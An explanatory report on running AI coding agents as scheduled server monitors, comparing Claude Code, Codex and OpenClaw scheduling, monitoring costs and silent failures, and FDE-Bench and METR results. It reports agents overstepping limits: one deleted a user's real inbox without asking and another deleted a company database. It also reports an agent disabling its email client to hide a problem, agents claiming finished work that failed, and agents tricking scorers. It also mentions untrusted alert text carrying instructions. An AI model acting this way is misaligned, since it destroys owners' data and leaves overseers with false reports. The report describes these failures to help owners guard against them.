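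He also tests a restore every day. An hour after the nightly backup, an automatic job creates a new database from it and counts the rows in one table. If the query works, the job stops the new database and keeps it until the next day's copy is ready. The test takes 20 to 30 minutes and leaves him with a recent copy that he can start quickly in an emergency.

A row count shows that the backup opens and contains data, but not that the data is recent. PocketOS's three-month-old backup would probably have passed this test. A better check looks up the date of the newest booking or homework submission and raises an alarm if that date is more than a day ago.

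## Agents that run on a schedule and watch services

A check on the age of the newest booking helps only if something runs it every day, and the coding agent that wrote it usually stops after sending its final report. The owner can have the agent write a monitoring script and set it to run under systemd or as a scheduled job. Or the owner can use the agent as the monitor, so that a model starts every hour, or every five minutes, and judges whether anything is wrong with the service.

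### A script or an agent as the monitor

Every time it runs, a monitoring script requests a page, compares the reply with a fixed rule and sends a message if the reply breaks it. It uses no tokens, and the owner can test it by switching the service off for a minute. But it detects only the faults its author thought of, so a script that only checks whether the page loads would miss an empty film library like Akita's.

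An agent that reads the same page may identify the missing films as a fault, even though nobody wrote a rule about them. But a model may judge the same page differently on two mornings. Each run also needs an internet connection, a valid login and a working model provider, and some of these can fail along with the service. If a home connection goes down, an agent running there can't reach its model to report the outage.

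Some tools combine the two. Nous Research makes Hermes, an agent designed to run all the time. Its *Automate Anything with Cron* recommends jobs that run without a model for memory and disk alerts, and the user can ask Hermes to write the script. To watch a web page, Nous Research uses a Python script to fetch the page and compare it with the previous copy, and the agent judges whether the change matters. Claude Code's Monitor tool is similar: it runs a script in the background and passes each line of output to the model. Anthropic says this often uses fewer tokens and reacts faster than repeating a prompt.

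### Scheduled tasks in Claude Code

Anthropic used to call its main scheduling feature "routines" and now calls it cloud scheduled tasks. A task is a saved prompt with one or more code repositories and a set of connectors, which link it to services such as Slack. It runs on Anthropic's servers by default, so the user's laptop can be off. According to Anthropic, a run can start on a schedule, after an event on GitHub such as a new pull request (a proposed code change), or when another program sends a web request with the task's own token.

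The web request is the most useful trigger for monitoring. In one of Anthropic's examples, an ordinary monitoring program starts the agent only when errors pass a threshold, and sends it the text of the alert. The agent then looks up the error, compares it with recent code changes and drafts a fix for a person to review.

Claude Code labels the alert text as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt allows this. This is sensible because error messages often contain text that strangers typed into a website. The saved prompt therefore has to mention the alert explicitly, or the agent will treat the alert as background information.

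The selected repositories, the connectors and the network settings determine what a run can reach. Claude Code includes all of the user's connectors by default, and the agent can use them to write as well as read, so a task that only checks a website may also be able to post in Slack under the owner's name. The default network settings allow software repositories, cloud providers and common development sites, but generally not the owner's website. Unless the owner adds the site's address, a run that tries to check it gets a 403 error from Anthropic's network filter. Websites use the same code to refuse a visitor, so a careless agent could report a healthy site as broken. Even with its address added, a server like mgranda's, which accepts SSH only from a private network, would normally be out of reach.

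In June, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* said there were no approval prompts during a run, but some runs can now stop for approval. New cloud runs normally start in auto mode. If its classifier blocks too many actions, or the agent tries something that the user's rules reserve for approval, the run stops until someone opens it and answers. Anthropic's table of scheduling options lists "No" under permission prompts for cloud tasks, which readers could easily take as a promise that every run will finish. A monitor that stops for an answer at 3 a.m. may be no use until someone responds in the morning.

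Claude Code can also schedule work on the user's own computer. Its desktop app starts tasks that can read local files, but only while the app is open and the computer is awake. After a missed period, the app runs each task once and discards the older missed runs. The `/loop` command repeats a prompt inside an open session and expires after seven days, to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. That is long enough to watch a build, but if an owner uses it to watch a backup and then leaves for two weeks, the loop will not run in the second week.

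### Codex and OpenClaw

Scheduled runs in Codex are called automations. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, one type starts fresh each time, and another returns to an existing conversation and keeps its context. Findings go to an inbox, and Codex archives runs with nothing to report.

Automations never ask for approval if the organisation's policy allows this. An action that the sandbox blocks fails, so a run doesn't hang overnight. But both restricted sandbox modes block network access, so a check on a website also fails unless the owner writes a rule that permits the command. Full access would also let the check run, but OpenAI says it carries elevated risk, so a rule for one command is the better choice for a monitor.

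OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes a separate feature whose monitoring tasks look for changes and send a notification. On paid plans, these tasks can run at most once an hour.

OpenClaw continuously runs a process called the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the Gateway by default starts a model run every 30 minutes and tells the agent to follow a checklist in `HEARTBEAT.md`. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a fixed all-clear code, which OpenClaw discards. Since August 2026, these runs have shared a scheduler with all other timed jobs, and OpenClaw's *Automation* recommends a separate job for any check that needs its own timing. *Automation & Integrations*, a guide to the program, adds that a scheduled job can run a shell command or script instead of a prompt.

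| | Where it runs | Shortest interval | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud task | Anthropic's servers by default | 1 hour | A lapsed GitHub connection, a paused subscription or a used-up allowance |
| Claude Code desktop task | The user's computer | 1 minute | Closing the app, or sleep |
| Claude Code `/loop` | The user's computer | 1 minute | Ending the session, or seven days |
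| Codex automation on a project | The user's computer | Minutes, when tied to a conversation | Closing the app, or a missing project folder |
| OpenClaw heartbeat | The owner's computer or server | 30 minutes by default, adjustable | The Gateway process stopping |

### Two weeks on their own machines

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-documented trial of agents that run around the clock. The trial put OpenClaw agents on separate cloud VMs, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had 20 GB of storage, a shell, an email account and access to Discord. For two weeks, twenty researchers gave the agents work and also tried to trick or break them.

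Much of the trouble came during setup, before anyone attacked the agents. They often got stuck, and people had to install missing software for them. When chatting with an agent didn't help, the researchers gave a coding agent such as Claude Code access to its VM, which usually worked better. There were exceptions, such as one agent that set up its own email over several hours by comparing providers, finding command-line tools and correcting its wrong assumptions.

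The agents' heartbeats and timed jobs often failed to start, and some agents had no working timed jobs for the first few days. People noticed the failures and restarted the jobs, or sent the agent a message such as "check email". An OpenClaw update on 10 February partly fixed this. Even then, Shapira and colleagues did not see the agents use the scheduler to pursue a goal in steps unless a person explicitly told them to.

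Twenty researchers trying to break six agents will find more faults than an ordinary owner would, so the number of failures doesn't show how many to expect on a home server. But the scheduling faults did not result from attacks. People noticed these faults because they were in the chat every day, and an owner with one agent and a job would probably have noticed them later.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) re-examines these incidents and sorts them by cause. In one, someone got two agents to relay messages to each other endlessly, and the agents started background processes with no stopping condition. In another, agents kept saving large email attachments and notes until the mail server stopped working. Each save was reasonable on its own, and the agents carried on normally because they kept no count of what they had stored. Asking them whether all was well would therefore have been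 pointless, but a script that measured free disk space would have warned of the problem long before the server failed.

In *My New Coworker Is an AI Agent With Its Own Computer* (2026), Bernhard Hauser describes renting a VM from the hosting company Hetzner for €10 a month, installing Claude Code and getting it running in under 30 minutes. A few weeks later, it was reporting business figures for one of his firm's companies, researching search-engine opportunities and managing sales campaigns. According to the article's blurb on the site Indie Hackers, he "walked away", but he writes in the article that he has been refining the set-up ever since.

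Hauser reports no failures. He likes no longer having to open the dashboards, but checking them was the easiest way to notice a wrong figure. He advises keeping the VM away from anything important, since the agent controls it completely. But he also gave the agent access to the tools that run his business, and replacing the €10 server would not undo a mistake the agent made in those tools.

An agent can also fail suddenly after working well for weeks. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried an OpenClaw agent on a test inbox for weeks before she let it into her real one. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent then lost her original instruction and deleted the real inbox without asking. Yue noticed and ran to the computer to stop it.

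### What a check costs and how soon it detects a fault

Prices vary by model, but suppose one costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A check that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 500 then costs 4 cents for the input and half a cent for the output. An agent that runs this check every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, which cost $12.96.

Alternatively, a script can check every minute and call the agent only when something fails. An investigation requires more reading than a routine check. If it uses, say, 200,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, it costs 45 cents.

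| Arrangement | Model runs a day | Cost a day | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent checks every 5 minutes | 288 | $12.96 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Agent checks every hour | 24 | $1.08 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Script checks every minute and calls the agent twice a day | 2 | $0.90 | 30 seconds | 1 minute |

Each delay is the time from the start of a fault to the next check, excluding the time the check takes. The delays are also calculated as if the check can detect every fault, which favours the script.

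Over 30 days, the five-minute agent costs about $389, nearly twice as much as running mgranda's server for the same time. The script costs nothing on days when it doesn't call the agent, and would have to call it about 29 times a day to cost as much as the five-minute agent. The hourly agent is about as cheap as the script, but a website can be down for an hour before anybody hears about it, so it is better suited to slow problems such as an ageing backup or a disk that is filling up.

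Real bills could be lower or much higher. Model providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, and Claude Code starts five-minute loops 15 seconds early so that they run before the stored text expires. But 20,000 tokens is modest for an agent that carries its whole history. By OpenClaw's estimate, a heartbeat with the full conversation uses about 100,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At one heartbeat every 30 minutes, the input alone would cost $9.60 a day with the full conversation and 19 to 48 cents a day with fresh sessions.

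On a subscription, Claude Code's scheduled tasks draw on the same allowance as ordinary sessions. Once the allowance runs out, Anthropic rejects further runs until it resets, unless the account has extra credits. A long day of programming can therefore stop a scheduled monitor from running.

### Monitors that stop and alerts that never arrive

A monitor can stop without anyone noticing, because people also receive no alerts when all is well. If a user's GitHub connection expires, Claude Code skips the scheduled runs and turns the task off after 72 hours. A self-paced `/loop` in a background session ends if the process is down when the next run is due. ChatGPT may pause a task for inactivity, which can be a problem for a monitor that should rarely have anything to report.

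Self-hosted agents have a similar weakness. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, OpenClaw saves its jobs on disk, so they survive a restart, but the scheduler runs inside the Gateway. If the Gateway stops and nothing restarts it, every check stops too. Witcheer Almanac's *24/7 Hermes Agent on a Mac Mini* (2026) warns that a problem with launchd, the Mac's equivalent of systemd, can silently weaken supervision of Hermes's own gateway. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), which describes two platforms for research agents, lists crashes that needed a manual restart among the main barriers to wider use.

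A list of completed runs is weak evidence too. In Claude Code, "Succeeded" means the session ended without a reported failure. A run that couldn't reach the website can still count as a success, and the blocked request appears only in the transcript. The coding-agent company Cursor found that agents in the cloud have no way, in The Pragmatic Engineer's words, to "complain". A local agent mentions a warning in its reply and a person responds, but on a long cloud job nobody is there to read the warning. Cursor now regularly asks its agents about such problems and passes the answers to the team that maintains the agents' machines.

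Even a monitor that runs and finds a fault can fail to alert anyone. In OpenClaw's heartbeat settings, the default destination for messages is "none", so the agent can detect a full disk and send nothing. OpenClaw also discards any reply that starts or ends with the all-clear code, unless more than 300 characters remain after the code is removed. If an agent writes the code and then adds "but the backup is three days old", its owner will not receive the warning.

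Hermes, from Nous Research, checks some of this before each scheduled run, including whether it has the model provider's key and credentials for the messaging service. These checks catch missing settings, but not a rule with the wrong threshold or a message that lands in a spam folder. To catch those, someone has to cause a fault on purpose, for example by stopping a test service, and see whether the message arrives. An agent can cause the fault, but only the owner can confirm that the message reached their phone.

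### Alerts that never stop and repairs that hide the cause

People soon stop reading an alert that fires constantly. Often the cause is a rule that reacts to a single slow reply. Waiting for three failures in a row removes many false alarms. This delays the alert by two minutes if the check runs every minute, ten minutes if it runs every five minutes, and two hours if it runs hourly, which is another reason to use lightweight checks that can run often.

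Repeated alerts also cost money when each one starts an agent. If the script in the example called the agent every minute during an eight-hour overnight outage, it would start 480 investigations of the same fault and spend $216. The script should send one alert when the service goes down and one when it comes back, and perhaps a reminder every few hours. Anthropic's hourly limit on new runs would cap the bill, but identical alerts could use up that limit before a different fault occurred.

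A monitor that is allowed to make repairs can also hide the cause of a fault. An agent told to keep Zhou's Pi-hole running could have restarted it every time the synchronisation program stopped it, and Zhou would have seen only a few failed lookups and a series of successful repairs. A full disk is worse, because the quickest repair is to delete old logs, which may show what filled the disk.

An agent can also hide a problem instead of fixing it. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, one agent had no tool for deleting an email it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its email client without properly verifying that the information was gone. A monitoring agent told to clear an alert could similarly switch off the check.

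A few rules reduce these risks. The agent should save the logs and the service's status before it changes anything, and record every repair. It may restart a service once, but if the same fault returns within a day, it should leave the service alone and call a person. A separate script can enforce part of this by checking systemd's count of automatic restarts for each service and sending an alert when the count rises, even if every health check passes. That count leaves out manual restarts, so the script should also count the agent's own repairs. The agent should not have permission to edit the checks that measure its work.

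### A heartbeat that something else listens for

An external heartbeat alerts the owner when a monitor stops reporting. The monitor sends a short web request to a receiver on another machine after every completed check, and the receiver raises the alert if the next request doesn't arrive on time. OpenClaw's heartbeat works in the opposite direction, because it wakes the agent up.

The receiver might allow five minutes of silence from a script that checks every minute, and 26 hours from a nightly backup, so that a slow run doesn't cause a false alarm. It can detect that the monitor has stopped whatever the cause, because an expired login, a sleeping laptop, a crashed Gateway and a used-up allowance all result in silence.

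The request has to come at the end of the check. If a script sends it first and then crashes, the receiver will keep reporting that the monitor is healthy. A completed agent session does not prove that the check ran, because the agent might skip it or falsely report having done it. A small script should therefore send the request, and only after testing the agent's output, for example by confirming that today's report exists and includes the date of the newest booking.

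The receiver must also run somewhere that won't fail at the same time as the monitor. If they shared a server, one power cut would stop both. The receiver should also send its warnings by a different route, such as text message, because one expired token would block warnings from both if they used the same chat account.

The receiver can also break, and so can any monitor added to watch it. Instead of adding one, an owner can switch off the main monitor once a month, without telling the agent, and time how long the warning takes to arrive.

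## Success rates on 136 deployment tasks

*FDE-Bench*, a September 2026 preprint by Ding, Zhan and colleagues, describes 136 tasks in which an agent has to turn a program's source code into a running service or repair a service that no longer works. Of seven models, each tested on all the tasks, the best resolved 75.0% and the weakest 52.9%.

FDE stands for forward-deployed engineer, someone a software company sends to work inside a customer's organisation. Two benchmarks are named FDE-Bench, so a figure reported under that name could come from either. *FDE-Bench* by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) is unrelated to the 136 deployment tasks. It contains 49 business problems, on which the highest success rate is 6.12%.

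### What the agent receives

Each task starts with a ticket, a specification and a folder containing the program's code. The ticket is a request in ordinary language, like one from a customer's engineers, and the specification lists what must be true of the finished service. In 66 tasks the agent has to write new configuration files. In the other 70, the folder already contains configuration that Ding and colleagues broke deliberately.

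In 37 of the 136 tasks, the agent prepares a single Docker image, the packaged template from which Docker creates a container. Another 43 require a Compose file for several containers. The remaining 56 use Kubernetes, a system that starts containers, replaces those that fail and directs traffic to them.

One task concerns a depot whose staff look up parts on tablets. The agent has to set up the parts service, its database and Prometheus, a program that collects measurements from other programs. The service must answer on port 18400 and return an error code whenever the catalogue is unavailable. Added parts must still be there after the database container is replaced, and the database must reject a wrong password. Prometheus must collect a count of the requests. The agent decides everything else, such as which base image to use and how often the health checks run.

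All seven models used the same scaffold, which had four tools. They could make up to 40 tool calls on 114 of the tasks, and the limit on the others was between 35 and 55. There were also limits on time, cost and output. The agents could download container images and software packages, but an audit of the network logs found that the filter had blocked GitHub. Unlike Karpathy's agent, an agent that got stuck therefore couldn't research the problem freely online.

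### Grading by a fresh rebuild

When a run ends, the grader keeps only the files the task lists for submission. It discards the agent's running system, rebuilds the images and starts everything in a clean environment. Then it runs tests the agent has never seen. The agent's ticket includes a warning that someone will redeploy its files elsewhere. Ordinary programs, not language models, do all the grading.

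Suppose the parts service fails because a database table is missing. An agent could fix it by opening a shell in the running database and creating the table by hand, but after the rebuild the database is empty and the service fails again. To pass, the agent has to include the table's setup in its files so that every new installation creates it. For the same reason, Akita asked agents to write Ansible recipes instead of typing commands.

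*DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark on installing research software, instead inspects the final state of the agent's VM, so a repair made by hand can count. That is closer to what Karpathy asked for, since he wanted one working computer. A fresh rebuild is a better test for a service that someone will have to reinstall or move, but it also discards any damage the agent did. An agent that filled the disk or deleted a neighbouring service's data while producing a correct set of files would still get full marks.

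### Four gates and one score

Each submission has to pass four gates. The failures in the table are illustrations.

| Gate | What it tests | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The images build from the submitted files | A file asks for a package version that doesn't exist |
| Readiness | The services start, report that they are ready and stay up | The program crashes because it can't log in to the database |
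| Behaviour | The services respond correctly to requests | A new part doesn't appear in the catalogue |
| Conformance | The set-up meets the specification's other requirements | A password is stored as plain text in a configuration file |

A submission can't earn credit for behaviour or conformance unless it has passed the first two gates. After that, the two are independent of each other. If B, R, V and C stand for build, readiness, behaviour and conformance, and each is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then:

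Score = ¼ × (B + B×R + B×R×V + B×R×C)

In one task, the agent has to provide measurements of how busy a ledger service is. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed build, readiness and conformance but failed behaviour, so its score was ¼ × (1 + 1 + 0 + 1), or 0.75. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed all four gates and scored 1. Claude Sonnet 5 failed the build gate, which sets every term to zero, so it scored 0.

Sonnet 5 scored zero partly because of a defect in the benchmark. The grader tries to fetch a finished image by name before starting it, but the task's description of the grading omitted this step. Two Anthropic models failed at this step. Ding and colleagues disclose the defect but kept the task because six of the seven models passed the build gate. Removing the task would change each model's overall rate by less than one percentage point.

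A service can score 0.75 without doing its job. On the repair tasks, a submission that changes nothing averages 0.42, since much of the configuration already works. Ding and colleagues therefore count a task as resolved only if it passes all four gates, and the success rates below use that rule.

In an early version of the tasks, 58 of the 61 values that the hidden tests checked for appeared word for word in the specifications, and a simple program that copied them into its files resolved the pilot tasks. Ding and colleagues discarded those results and rewrote the specifications. They now admit a task only if their own solution resolves it and three trivial submissions fail: one that does nothing, one that copies the specification and one that uses a generic template.

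### An alert that must also stay silent

In nine tasks, the agent writes or repairs an alert. The grader causes a fault and checks that the alert fires, then runs the service without the fault and checks that the alert does not fire.

Either half of the test would be easy to pass alone, because an alert that fires all the time passes the first and one with no connection to the service passes the second. An owner can run the first half at home by stopping a test service and checking whether a message arrives. The second half takes longer because the owner has to leave a healthy service running and count the messages.

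### Results for seven models

| Model | All 136 tasks | New configurations (66) | Repairs (70) | Median tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 62.1% | 87.1% | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8% | 57.6% | 87.1% | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.9% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.9% | 50.0% | 88.6% | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.2% | 42.4% | 88.6% | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2% | 51.5% | 74.3% | 11 |
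| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.9% | 36.4% | 68.6% | 37.5 |

The order at the top could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.6 Flash resolved only three more tasks than Sonnet 5, and if the two were equally good, a difference at least that large would still occur more than half the time (p = 0.59). A gap as large as the one between the top and bottom models would be much less likely to occur by chance (p = 0.0015).

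The models also failed on different tasks. The best single model resolved 102 of the 136 tasks, but 126 were resolved by at least one of the seven models. An owner could therefore sometimes get a failed job done by giving it to a second model, but would first need a test that detects the failure.

A limit on steps or time cut off 226 of the 952 runs. In 123 of these, the files already passed every gate while the agent was still working. The other 103 account for about a third of all failures, and some of them might have succeeded with a higher limit. But GPT-5.6 Terra resolved nearly as many tasks as Sonnet 5 with less than a third of the tool calls, so allowing more steps is not the only way to improve results.

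The agent submitted its files as finished in 719 runs, and 203 of those submissions (28%) failed. This is the closest the results come to showing how often agents wrongly claim to have finished. The figure is rough because some agents may have reported problems when they submitted, and some services may have worked until the grader rebuilt them.

### Repairs and new configurations

On average, the seven models succeeded on 82.0% of repairs and 51.3% of new configurations. Every model did better on repairs, with gaps ranging from 20.9 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46.1 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

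The repair tasks and the new tasks were different, and the new ones may have been harder, so the gap doesn't show how much it helps to start from a broken version of the answer. Some gap is still to be expected, because a repair starts with files in which most choices are already right, and the ticket usually describes a symptom that the agent can trace. An agent with an empty configuration has to make every choice itself, and it fails if it makes one wrong choice at any gate.

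The lower column is therefore more relevant to someone who wants a new service, and even the best model failed on more than a third of the tasks there. The higher column may also overstate how well agents maintain old servers, because Ding and colleagues introduced the faults deliberately and knew how to fix them. A server that its owner has patched for years may have several faults that nobody has identified.

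### Builds but does not run

| First gate failed | Runs | Agent had submitted | Stopped by a limit on steps or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 52 | 24 | 22 |
| Readiness | 110 | 66 | 43 |
| Behaviour | 97 | 64 | 33 |
| Conformance | 54 | 49 | 5 |

Seven of the 313 failures ended in other ways, six of them because the model's output was cut short.

Agents failed most often at readiness, as Ding and colleagues had predicted. They argue that the files for building and deploying an image are static text, and that models have seen many public examples. A failed build also stops with an error that usually points to the faulty line. Getting a service ready, however, depends on how several programs behave together, so the agent has to start them, wait, read the logs and try again, and each check uses up some of its limited tool calls.

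An agent can get this wrong by overlooking start-up order. According to Docker's *Control startup and shutdown order in Compose*, Compose by default waits only until a container is running, so the parts service may crash because it starts before its database is ready. The agent can easily miss this fault in its own tests because the database may still be running from an earlier attempt, whereas everything in the clean environment starts from nothing.

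Kubernetes adds health checks that can themselves cause a failure. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes three types. A startup probe tests whether the program has started, a liveness probe leads Kubernetes to restart a container that has stopped working, and a readiness probe determines whether the container receives traffic. If an agent sets a liveness probe to begin after ten seconds but the program needs thirty to load, Kubernetes may restart the container repeatedly before the program finishes loading. In that case the service never becomes available, even though the image works and the configuration is valid.

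Passing readiness is weak evidence that a service works. Of the 952 runs, 900 passed the build gate and 790 of those also passed readiness, but 151 of the 790 (19%) then failed on behaviour or conformance. Similarly, Willison's first result file existed but was blank. The generic template passed build and readiness but failed both behaviour and conformance on 100 of the 136 tasks.

Failures at the conformance gate would be the hardest for an owner to notice, because the service runs and answers correctly but may, for example, expose a password. In 49 of these 54 cases, the agent had submitted the work as finished.

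### Monitoring was not the hardest part

The average success rate was 73.1% on health monitoring tasks, 67.1% on building containers and 65.2% on orchestration, which means getting containers to run and work together. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse on monitoring than on containers, by about one percentage point. Ding and colleagues had also predicted, incorrectly, that monitoring would be the hardest type of work, because an alert has to pass both halves of its test.

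The mix of tasks probably explains part of monitoring's lead. Repairs make up 21 of the 34 monitoring tasks (62%), but only about half of the tasks in the other two groups. If every group had matched the overall success rates for repairs and for new configurations, monitoring would still have led with about 70%, compared with 66% for containers and 67% for orchestration.

These tasks involve setting up probes, measurements and alerts. They do not test an agent that wakes every hour and judges whether a service is healthy.

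### Ten tasks that no model resolved

All seven models failed on the same ten tasks, all of them new configurations. Three of these tasks use Kubernetes, including one that combines five services. The other seven each require only a single container image, but even after 40 steps the agents failed because they used the wrong base image, used a wrong package version or broke a rule about what the image may contain.

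Ding and colleagues tried some tasks with Claude Opus 5, a larger model than Sonnet 5, in late July. It resolved 11 of the first 12, taking 5 to 46 steps per task and never reaching a limit. The only failure was the ledger task with the incomplete description. Ding and colleagues then picked six harder tasks and have records for four. Opus 5 resolved three of these. An error in the connection to the model interrupted the fourth run, so they don't count it, although the files it left behind passed.

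In total, 14 of the 15 valid runs succeeded, including on four of the ten tasks that none of the seven other models had completed. This suggests those four were hard for the models but not impossible. The 14 out of 15 can't be compared with Gemini's 75.0%, because Ding and colleagues selected the tasks, used earlier versions of them and no longer have the record of how they chose the first 12.

### One engineer directing Sonnet 5

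A junior forward-deployed engineer who had not helped build the benchmark and couldn't see the hidden tests also attempted 25 of the tasks. In one pass, directing Sonnet 5 in Claude Code with web search turned off, the engineer resolved 23. Sonnet 5 alone had resolved 18 of the same 25.

| | Sonnet 5 alone resolved it | Sonnet 5 alone failed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with Sonnet 5 resolved it | 17 | 6 |
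| Engineer with Sonnet 5 failed | 1 | 1 |

Only the seven tasks with different outcomes provide evidence about which arrangement is better, and the engineer won six of them. If each had been a coin toss, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur one time in eight. Ding and colleagues report this as p = 0.125. Researchers commonly require a probability below one in twenty before they treat a difference as established.

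Even a much larger sample wouldn't separate the engineer's effect from the scaffold's. The engineer used Claude Code, which has more features than the four-tool scaffold Sonnet 5 had when it worked alone, so some of the five extra successes may have come from the better scaffold. To separate the two effects, Ding and colleagues would have to run Claude Code with Sonnet 5 on the same tasks with nobody directing it. They also didn't record how long the engineer took, so the extra successes could have required anything from a few short hints to days of close attention.

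The engineer resolved `containerize-feedback-api-read-only`, one of the ten tasks that all seven models had failed, and later the ledger task, which both Anthropic models had failed because of a missing grading step. So a person directing Sonnet 5 can get past at least some obstacles that stopped it when it worked alone, as Willison did with his question about PyTorch. But the engineer still failed two tasks, both at the conformance gate, where the service works but breaks a requirement.

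### What the percentages leave out

Ding and colleagues ran each model only once on each task. A rate of 75% could mean that Gemini 3.6 Flash always resolves the same three-quarters of the tasks, or that it has a 75% chance on each. These are very different for someone with one server to set up. The confidence interval for Gemini, 67.1% to 81.5%, describes variation between tasks, so it can't show which is true. For *FDE-Gym*, a benchmark of work for business customers, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran every task three times because single runs overstate reliability.

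The grader seems fairly consistent. In 90 repeated tests of the reference solutions for 30 tasks, every named check gave the same result each time. However, these tests covered only correct solutions, and some timed checks can fail when the grading computer is busy.

The tasks also leave out several difficulties in the cases from 2025 and 2026. Every task runs on Linux with a common x86 processor, so Willison's problem with an ARM machine couldn't arise. The tasks include no real credentials, customer data or Terraform, so an agent can't make the mistakes that emptied PocketOS's and Grigorev's databases. The specification also tells the agent what the service must do. Yang and colleagues point out that deployment benchmarks generally provide these requirements, whereas customers often leave important ones unstated.

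Stronger models have appeared since. The main results don't include Opus 5, and Ding and colleagues report no runs with Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which Yang and colleagues tested on their business tasks. The benchmark was designed for a top success rate between 35% and 60%, and the best model tested had already exceeded that range.

Repeating the runs would be cheap. Ding and colleagues spent about $28 on 225 new runs for the current version, or 12 cents each. At that price, two more attempts by every model at every task would cost roughly $240 in model fees.

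## How success changes with the length and kind of task

On most FDE-Bench tasks, an agent could make at most 40 tool calls. Moving a home server can take hundreds, and each one is another chance to make a mistake. Small error rates add up quickly over that many calls, although real runs don't closely follow a simple calculation of this effect.

### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose each step has a 99% chance of success, no step affects another, and a single error ruins the job. The chance of completing n steps is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100.

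If the agent notices and repairs four in five errors, only 0.2% of steps end in a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps returns to 82%.

| | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps fail | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| Half as many errors | 90% | 61% | 22% |
| Four errors in five repaired | 96% | 82% | 55% |

Avoiding four errors in five would have the same effect as repairing them, but it is usually harder because the agent would have to get better at every kind of step, including steps on hardware it has never encountered. One good test can catch errors from all the steps before it. If Willison's agent had searched its output file for the article's headline, it would have found the fault whether the cause was the model, the prompt or the code that saved the text.

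An agent can't recover from an error that nobody can undo, even if it notices the error immediately. If PocketOS's agent had noticed its mistake a second after the deletion, it would still have been too late. Checks on steps like that have to happen before the agent runs the command.

### Why real steps are not independent

In the calculation, one error ruins the job, but real agents often make errors and recover. On *DeployBench*, where agents install research software on new VMs, the 74 successful runs averaged about six failed commands each (463 in total), while the 181 failed runs averaged 13.

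After a command failed, agents in successful runs read the logs or changed the command 53% of the time, compared with 36% in failed runs, where they more often waited or ran the same command again. These percentages are rough because keyword rules classified the responses.

Errors also share causes. An unsuitable version of PyTorch can break every later step that uses it, and one correction can fix them all, as happened in Willison's run. Misreading the instruction is worse, because the agent will probably write a test with the same mistake in it and may then catch far fewer than four errors in five.

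Adding a tester agent helps only somewhat. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026), one agent using the small model GPT-5-mini solved 29.6% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. With a tester and a summariser, both using the same model, the rate rose to 34.1%. The tester probably approved a lot of faulty work, since about two-thirds of all trials failed but it sent nothing back in 72% of the trials with a record of its decisions.

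Repeated runs show that failures cluster on particular tasks. In *DevOps-Gym*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code five times on each of 50 tasks, with an average success rate of 18.8%. The agent solved 26% of the tasks at least once, compared with the roughly 65% expected if every task had the same chance of success and the runs were independent.

Success still depends partly on luck. Over three runs, Sander and colleagues' single agent solved 38 of 89 tasks at least once, but only 42% of those in all three. Retrying helps with tasks an agent sometimes solves, but tasks it never solves require a change to the model, the tools or the instruction.

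### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by the estimated time skilled people need to complete it. It runs a model on a set of mostly software tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as task length increases. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A task's length is the time a typical skilled person would need to do it, regardless of how fast the agent works. Karpathy's agent worked for half an hour, but he said the job would have taken a weekend, so it would count as a weekend-long task, or a shorter one if a typical skilled person could do it faster.

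In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon at about 3 hours. To cut the failure rate from one in two to one in five, an owner would therefore have to give the model tasks less than a fifth as long.

The gap is wider than a constant error rate would produce. If the model were equally likely to fail in each hour of human work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 16 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 5 hours. The measured value is lower, which suggests that the model fails on some fairly short tasks and succeeds on some very long ones, so length is only part of what makes a task hard.

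Someone leaving an agent alone with valuable data would want a success rate closer to 99%. The constant-rate calculation gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. A logistic curve, the S-shaped kind METR uses, drawn through 3 and 16 hours gives about 4 minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, and the real value would be hard to measure because a few faulty tasks could easily cause more failures than the model's own mistakes.

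METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the figure for Mythos Preview gives little indication of how much longer its horizon might be. If an agent cheats by tricking the scoring program, METR can count the run as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out, and each choice can give a different horizon. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published three values that depend on this choice, and did not consider them robust.

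These horizons don't apply directly to servers. A scored software task generally has a clear goal, an automatic test and an environment that nobody else is using. Zhou's migration, by contrast, stalled on a control-panel switch that the agent didn't know about. Scoring also stops at the end of the task, but a server has to keep working after its next reboot.

### Benchmarks closer to server work

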